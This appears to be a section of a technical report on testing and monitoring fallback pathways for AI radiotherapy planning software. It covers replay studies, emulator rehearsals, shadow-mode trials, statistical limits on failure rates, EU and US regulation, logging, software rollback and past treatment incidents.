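People behave differently once they know what a test is about. In the Houston margin study, Court and colleagues added a third round after margins had come up, and one physicist who had earlier ignored margins began flagging them. A clinic should mix several kinds of error in its tests and avoid testing the same reviewer twice on the same kind. It should also include plenty of sound plans. In the checklist study, half the plans contained an error, far more than in normal practice, which may have kept the reviewers unusually alert.

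### Replaying past patients

Replaying past sessions can show what would have happened if staff had skipped a step. In *Minimizing human interference in an online fully automated daily adaptive radiotherapy workflow*, Azzarouali, Goudschaal and colleagues (2024) reran 340 adaptive sessions for 17 bladder cancer patients in Amsterdam. Staff had corrected at least one contour in 96% of the original sessions. In the replay, the software made each plan from the uncorrected contours, and the team measured each plan's dose on the corrected ones.

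The tumour bed received an extra dose, or boost. Only 65% of the replayed sessions met the coverage requirement for the boost, and coverage fell as low as 70% in some. Median coverage fell by only 0.42 percentage points, so the median alone understates the need for the corrections. The larger target, which included the whole bladder and the pelvic lymph nodes, met its requirement in 95% of sessions. All the failures were in two patients, one of whom had a diverticulum, a pouch in the bladder wall, that the AI outlined poorly.

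Based on these results, uncorrected contours might be an acceptable emergency fallback for most patients without a boost, but not for those with one. Sessions missed the boost requirement 17% of the time when the bladder's volume was within 50 cm³ of its volume on the planning scan, and 54% of the time when the difference was more than 150 cm³. A large difference could therefore serve as a trigger for insisting on careful correction, although 17% is still too high to skip it on other days.

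A replay also needs a trustworthy reference. In the Essen study, Guberina and colleagues found that physicians left most of an algorithm's error uncorrected, so a physician-corrected contour can still contain the AI's mistake. They avoided this problem in their test by using parts of the target close to fixed landmarks, such as the edge of the pubic bone, and copying the true boundary from the earlier scan.

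They then checked the effect on dose. Even with a consensus of the physicians' corrected outlines, 23% of the difficult regions would have received an effective dose below 95% at a 3 mm margin, and 8% at a 7 mm margin. A clinic can use the same method to check whether its margins are wide enough to cover the errors that remain after review.

Staff also need to know that a replay uses the same scan and software settings as the original. CT-PrepAgent stores a digital fingerprint of both with each decision. In tests, it accepted nine unchanged replays and rejected nine in which the team had altered the input, the processing plan or the output.

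### Rehearsing in an emulator and on the machine

An emulator runs the clinical software without a treatment machine. The Ethos emulator accepts any CT or cone-beam scan as the image of the day, according to *Pelvic dose accumulation accuracy in a CBCT based online adaptive radiotherapy system*. Staff can therefore load a scan with a very full bladder or a large pocket of gas and practise the whole response to it.

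Clinics can also time a fallback in an emulator. *Simulation-free cone beam CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for metastatic spinal cord compression* describes emulated sessions timed in five steps: anatomy review, target review, contour editing, optimisation and plan review. One experienced therapist carried out every session, so newer staff will probably take longer. Emulator times also leave out part of the session. *Technical feasibility of novel immunostimulatory low‐dose radiation for polymetastatic disease* notes that its emulated sessions didn't include patient positioning, scanning, plan quality checks or beam delivery, and that the emulator's hardware differed from the clinical system's.

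Staff can cover some of these steps by rehearsing on the real machine with a phantom, an artificial stand-in for the patient. *Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi‐vendor environment* (Olberg, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Massachusetts General Hospital prepared for its Ethos. For a week before it opened, staff from every role practised adaptive sessions on a pelvis phantom several times a day.

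Training before the opening exposed a serious network fault. Some staff didn't log out properly from a shared workstation, and their connections stayed open. Once too many were open, the machine couldn't deliver any treatment until someone restarted the workstation. A test with one user at a time would probably have missed the fault. The hospital programmed the workstation to restart every night until the manufacturer supplied a better design.

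Other problems appeared only in clinical use. Several times in the first six months, planners set up ordinary plans as adaptive ones by mistake, because the adaptive templates began with "ART" and came first in an alphabetical list. No patient received a wrong plan. The team also found that some of the Ethos computers could be restarted only by the manufacturer's software engineers, who worked from 8 am to 5 pm Eastern time. A clinic that treats patients in the evening should rehearse an evening outage and call the real support number during the rehearsal.

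Some rehearsals should also leave out the physician who knows the patient, because Wegener and colleagues ranked that physician's unexpected absence as the top risk in Würzburg. The deputy then has to work from the notes, which tests whether the notes are good enough.

### Running silently beside normal care

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system processes data from current patients, but the clinicians treating them can't see its output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends this stage because it exposes the system to the hospital's actual mix of cases and scan quality. The guide also requires developers to document tests on difficult inputs, such as images with severe metal artefacts, before clinicians start using the output.

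Staff can test a recovery pathway by comparing each trigger with what the clinicians did. If the software would have escalated a case that the physician approved, either decision could be wrong, so a second physician should review the disagreement without knowing which decision came from the software.

Running the system in shadow mode, with its output hidden, protects patients but limits the test. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* notes that shadow mode removed the risk of automation bias during its evaluation. Shadow mode therefore can't show how much automation bias the system will cause later, so testing for it requires planted errors.

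A silent trial can also be too short to include rare problems. In Rochester, staff aborted nine of roughly 1,000 adaptive sessions. At that rate, a silent trial of 100 sessions would have about a 40% chance of including no aborted sessions (0.991¹⁰⁰). *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare, so each clinic has to set the length and pass marks itself. It should do this before the trial starts, and plan separate checks for after deployment.

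### Why each failure type needs its own result

A combined score depends on how many faults of each type the testers happened to include. Suppose a pathway handles every missing file but no wrong contours. It would score 90% on a test with 90 missing files and 10 wrong contours, but 10% on a test with 10 missing files and 90 wrong contours.

The studies above contain several examples.

| Test | Combined result | Weakest failure type |
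|---|---|---|
| CT-PrepAgent without the expert rules | 20 of 30 repairable faults recovered | 0 of 5 with missing metadata and 0 of 5 with excluded series |
| Physicists without a checklist | 68% of errors caught | 25% for a plan scaled to the wrong dose |
| Trainee physicists with a checklist | 70% of errors caught | 17% for wrong target coverage |

Only one of the six trainees noticed that the target coverage was wrong, although a clinic might conclude from their 70% result that its reviewers catch most errors. Experienced physicists caught that error 50% of the time without a checklist and every time with one. A clinic should therefore separate its results by both staff role and failure type.

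### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a fallback works in all 30 of its tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Even after 30 successful repairs, CT-PrepAgent's fallback could still have a failure rate as high as about 9.5%. For any single fault type, with only five repairs, the rate could be as high as 45%.

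| Trials with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

In larger tests with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if one does. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets that target but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure.

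The trials also have to be independent. Running the same case three times mostly tests whether the software is consistent. If Jiang and colleagues' 360 mismatched identifiers came from 120 cases run three times each, as the design of their other tests suggests, the upper limit on the failure rate with the gates on is about 2.5% instead of 0.8%. The limit also applies only to faults like those in the test, so a test with 300 missing files doesn't measure how often the system fails on wrong contours.

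Software can run 300 different cases for each failure type overnight, but at Amsterdam's median of 33 minutes per session, 300 staff rehearsals of one failure type would take 165 hours. For steps that depend on a person, the clinic should assume that people will miss errors about as often as they did in the planted-error studies, and add a software check where possible.

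## Regulation, monitoring and software rollback

A recovery pathway that passes every test can still stop working a year later because the vendor has updated the software, the clinic has bought a new scanner, or the planners who rehearsed the fallbacks have left. Laws and standards cover part of this problem, but they place most duties on manufacturers and rarely mention fallbacks directly.

| Text | Who has to act | Status in December 2026 |
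|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 (oversight and robustness) | Manufacturer | Law, but applies to medical devices only from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (use of high-risk systems) | Hospital | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (staff AI literacy) | Both | Binding now |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Mainly the manufacturer | Binding now, with a reform under debate |
| US rules on reporting device injuries | Both | Binding now |
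| US guidance on change control plans and closed-loop devices | Manufacturer | Final, but only recommendations |
| IEC 60601-1-10 and ISO 14971 | Manufacturer | Voluntary standards that help to show compliance |

### What European law requires

Two articles of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, come closest to requiring a recovery pathway. Article 14 requires a manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, so a manufacturer could comply without them.

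The European Union's AI Act will normally class AI planning software as high-risk, because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties for such products until August 2028. Software already on sale by then can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. An old version that a clinic keeps for rollback may therefore never have to meet the duties in Articles 14 and 15, so the clinic should check for itself that staff can stop it safely.

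Article 26 requires hospitals themselves to monitor the system, suspend it if they suspect a risk, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act. The July amendment lets the European Commission limit many of the manufacturer's duties where device law already gives equal protection, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. Hospitals must already support their staff's AI literacy, though the amended rule doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

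The 2028 duties could still change. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a Commission proposal to move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply only if further legislation introduces them. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements while keeping rules on documentation and human oversight for hospitals that use high-risk devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament is expected to vote in mid-December, after which negotiations with the member states can begin.

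A clinic has little reason to wait for the outcome. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from a single software fault as far as possible. The EU's radiation protection directive, which member states apply through national law, also requires radiotherapy departments to study the risk of accidental exposures and to record and analyse any that occur.

### US guidance and international standards

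In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device may need to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can reduce this work with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, though changes outside the plan may still need one. The plan is optional, but a manufacturer that uses one must follow it.

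The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2024) reports that the final guidance added a section on version control. Before accepting automatic updates, a clinic should ask the vendor whether the authorised plan also covers returning to an earlier version.

The FDA also published a 67-page draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the draft as covering the whole life of a product. The final version would still only make recommendations, and the FDA put it on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, to be published as resources permit.

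Planning agents built on language models fit these documents badly. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper would rate risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA paper also considers how to weigh under-escalation against over-escalation in tools that direct patients to care. It is neither policy nor draft guidance, so a clinic can't rely on it to define an acceptable rate of missed escalations.

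IEC 60601-1-10, a standard for devices that measure the patient and adjust treatment automatically, has the most explicit text on fallbacks. It uses the term "fallback mode" for the state such a device enters when automatic control can't continue, as when an insulin pump returns to manual mode. The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices also recommends planning for this transition. Neither document covers radiotherapy planning software whose plans a clinician approves, but a clinic can likewise specify in advance what triggers the fallback, what the system does during it and how staff will know it has started.

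Under ISO 14971, the general standard for managing device risks, a fallback is a risk control. The manufacturer has to verify that each control exists and works, check whether it creates new risks, and keep collecting information after the device is sold. The check for new risks is easy to skip. Würzburg's manual session records, for example, filled a gap between two systems but introduced new errors.

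### What to log when a trigger fires

The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk AI after sale, including a voluntary template. Until then, a clinic could start with these fields:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Patient, session and time since the first scan | Shows whether the decision came in time |
| Trigger, measured value and limit | Lets staff test a different limit on past cases |
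| Versions of the model, trigger settings and goal templates | Finds the affected patients after a faulty update |
| Fallback offered, fallback used and who decided | Shows which fallbacks work and which ones staff avoid |
| Clinician's edits, in millimetres and in dose | Separates cosmetic corrections from important ones |
| Later verdict on whether the case needed review | Gives the false escalation rate |

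The log should also include every case in which the trigger ran without firing and every case in which it couldn't run. Otherwise, a month with no escalations could mean either that 500 cases were sound or that the check never restarted after a power cut. Some side effects of radiotherapy appear years later, so six months of storage is too short, and the entries should stay with the treatment record.

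Khashu recommends tracking how often users override a system and how the system affects workload and different groups of patients. Zhu and colleagues cite Waymo, a driverless car company that judges its cars partly by how often someone has to intervene. In a planning clinic, the closest equivalents are the escalation rate, the share of cases that end in each fallback, and the size of clinicians' edits.

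These figures need separate charts for each disease site and software version. A rise in the use of scheduled plans, for instance, might mean that adapted plans have got worse or that a cautious physician is covering for a colleague. If clinicians override most alerts from one trigger, its limit may be wrong, or they may have stopped reading the alerts. Larger edits can be a sign of drift, which Zhu and colleagues consider a growing risk for planning models that stay the same while treatment techniques change.

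### When the escalation rate falls

Suppose a clinic plans 1,000 cases a quarter and its contouring trigger flags 60 of them. After a software update, it flags 20. The new model may make fewer mistakes, or it may give more extreme probabilities, so that its uncertainty rarely reaches the old limit even when it is wrong.

| | Before the update | Better model | Broken trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 50 | 15 | 50 |
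| Errors flagged | 40 | 12 | 13 |
| Sound cases flagged | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Total flags | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors among unflagged cases | 10 of 940 | 3 of 980 | 37 of 980 |

Staff can't tell from the flagged cases whether the trigger is broken or the model is better, because about 60% of flags are correct in both scenarios. They have to review cases that the trigger let through. If they review a random 100 of these 980 cases and catch every error, they have a 91% chance of finding at least two errors if the trigger is broken and a 3% chance if the model is better. At 15 minutes a case, the audit takes 25 hours, which is reasonable after a major update.

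An easier check is to run stored cases with known errors through the system after every update. If the trigger no longer flags a case, staff need to look at the new contour, since the updated model may no longer make the mistake. The clinic should also compare the mix of patients between quarters, because fewer hip implants would lower the escalation rate even if the software had not changed.

### Keeping the earlier version ready

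Software rollback changes the version used by the whole clinic, unlike returning to an earlier plan, which affects one patient's treatment. The clinic has to keep the old model together with its calibration, trigger limits, goal templates and connections to other systems. If staff restore the old model but keep the new trigger limits, they create a combination that nobody has tested.

The old version also becomes less reliable as a fallback when the systems around it change. Staff should run a fixed set of past cases through it every month, and after any change to a scanner, the record system or a treatment machine, then compare the output with the stored results. They should keep the old version ready at least until patients who were in treatment at the time of the update have finished. A course of 38 sessions, like the one in Rochester, takes nearly eight weeks at five sessions a week.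 Problems can take time to appear, so three months is a sensible minimum.

A clinic often can't roll back the software alone, because the vendor controls which versions it supports. The contract should specify who can restore the old version, how quickly, and whether that person is available during treatment hours.

A planning agent that depends on another company's language model is harder to roll back. Changes to the model, prompts, guardrails or user interface can alter its behaviour, as Mondaq notes, and the company may withdraw the old model. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether manufacturers should monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. A clinic can store a fixed model locally, though the small local model in OpenGray handled impossible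 requests badly. A rule-based script or a human planner may be the better fallback.

### Deciding when to go back

Waiting for error statistics before rolling back a new software version is usually too slow. Suppose the old version made a serious error in 2% of cases and the new one makes them in 6%. A rule to suspend the new version after four serious errors in its first 50 cases would catch this increase only about 35% of the time, though it would suspend an equally good version only about 2% of the time. One serious error that reaches an approved plan for an unknown reason should therefore be enough to suspend the new version that day.

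Khashu argues that a hospital needs someone with the authority to suspend a system. In practice, this means naming a physicist for every shift who can do so without calling a meeting. Suspension should come first because it is quick and easy to reverse. Before restoring the old version, the physicist needs to find out whether it has the same fault and why the vendor replaced it. If the update corrected a dose calculation error or a security hole, rolling back would reintroduce it, and planning by hand would be safer.

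### Patients treated with plans from the newer version

Rolling back the software doesn't change the plans that it has already produced. Staff can deal with them in this order:

1. Use the log to list every patient whose contours, reference plan or adapted plan came from the suspended version.
2. Start with the patients who have the next sessions, and among these, with short courses and high doses per session.
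3. Hold treatment for any patient whose plan the fault could have made unsafe, until a physicist has checked it with software that doesn't share the fault.
4. Recalculate the dose already delivered, using corrected contours or densities.
5. Have the radiation oncologist decide whether to continue, make a new plan or compensate for the error.

Many of these plans will be sound, and replacing all of them could introduce new errors. If the fault only slowed planning, a patient can continue with the approved plan.

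Suppose a prostate patient should receive 60 Gy in 20 sessions. After eight sessions, staff discover that a contour error left one part of the target with 2.7 Gy per session instead of 3 Gy. That part has received 21.6 Gy, 2.4 Gy too little. Reaching 60 Gy there would take 3.2 Gy in each of the remaining 12 sessions. The oncologist may decide against this, because a higher dose per session can do more harm to healthy tissue nearby, and the rectum may be close to its dose limit. A new plan should then at least prevent the shortfall from growing.

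In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff also need to confirm that the old version can read a reference plan made by the new one. If it can't, they have to make a new reference plan before the next session.

### Planning by hand during an outage

When the planning AI is unavailable, patients in a conventional course can usually continue because the treatment machine already has their plans, but new patients have to wait. In an adaptive clinic, the outage affects every session, and staff may have to use scheduled plans or backup plans for another machine.

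Suppose a clinic starts treating 15 patients a week, and each plan takes one hour of a planner's time with AI and four hours without it. Planning all 15 by hand would take 60 hours. If the planners have only 40 hours, they can make ten plans, and five patients have to wait. The clinic should decide beforehand how to choose the ten, with emergencies and fast-growing tumours first. It also needs planning software that works without the AI, and copies of the goal templates and current prescriptions that staff can open if the network is down.

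A clinic can fall back on manual planning only if its staff can still do it. Zhu and colleagues link overreliance on automation in other industries to complacency and silent failures. Experienced planners may get slower, and people who trained after the AI was introduced may never have learned to plan by hand. A reasonable minimum is for each planner to make one plan a month by hand, from the dose goals to the finished plan, and have a colleague review it. If each plan takes three extra hours, six planners would need 18 extra hours a month. Physicians should also draw some targets without seeing an AI outline. The clinic can record how long both tasks take and use those times in its outage plan.

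### Recorded incidents

Detailed public accounts of AI planning systems failing in clinical use are scarce, so two of the most useful cases involve older software. In 2000 and 2001, staff at Panama's National Oncology Institute entered the shapes of shielding blocks in a way that the planning system accepted but that made it miscalculate treatment times. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that 28 patients received too much radiation. The software gave no warning to trigger a review, and staff didn't check the treatment times by hand, though a simple independent calculation could have exposed the error.

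In 2005, a New York hospital's computer kept crashing while a physicist was saving a revised radiation plan for a man with tongue cancer, according to a 2010 investigation by *The New York Times*. The system lost the instructions for the leaves that shape the beam, and the machine treated him three times with the leaves wide open. Staff ran the test that revealed the error only after the third session. A recovery pathway should therefore treat a crash while saving as a trigger, and lock the plan until someone has compared the machine's settings with the approved ones.

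The Rochester session in which the Ethos failed to register a finished plan ended better, since staff had a scheduled plan they could use. Few such successes appear in official records, because US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused but can choose whether to report a malfunction that harmed nobody. A clinic that wants to learn from fallbacks that worked will mostly have to rely on its own log and on those that colleagues publish.
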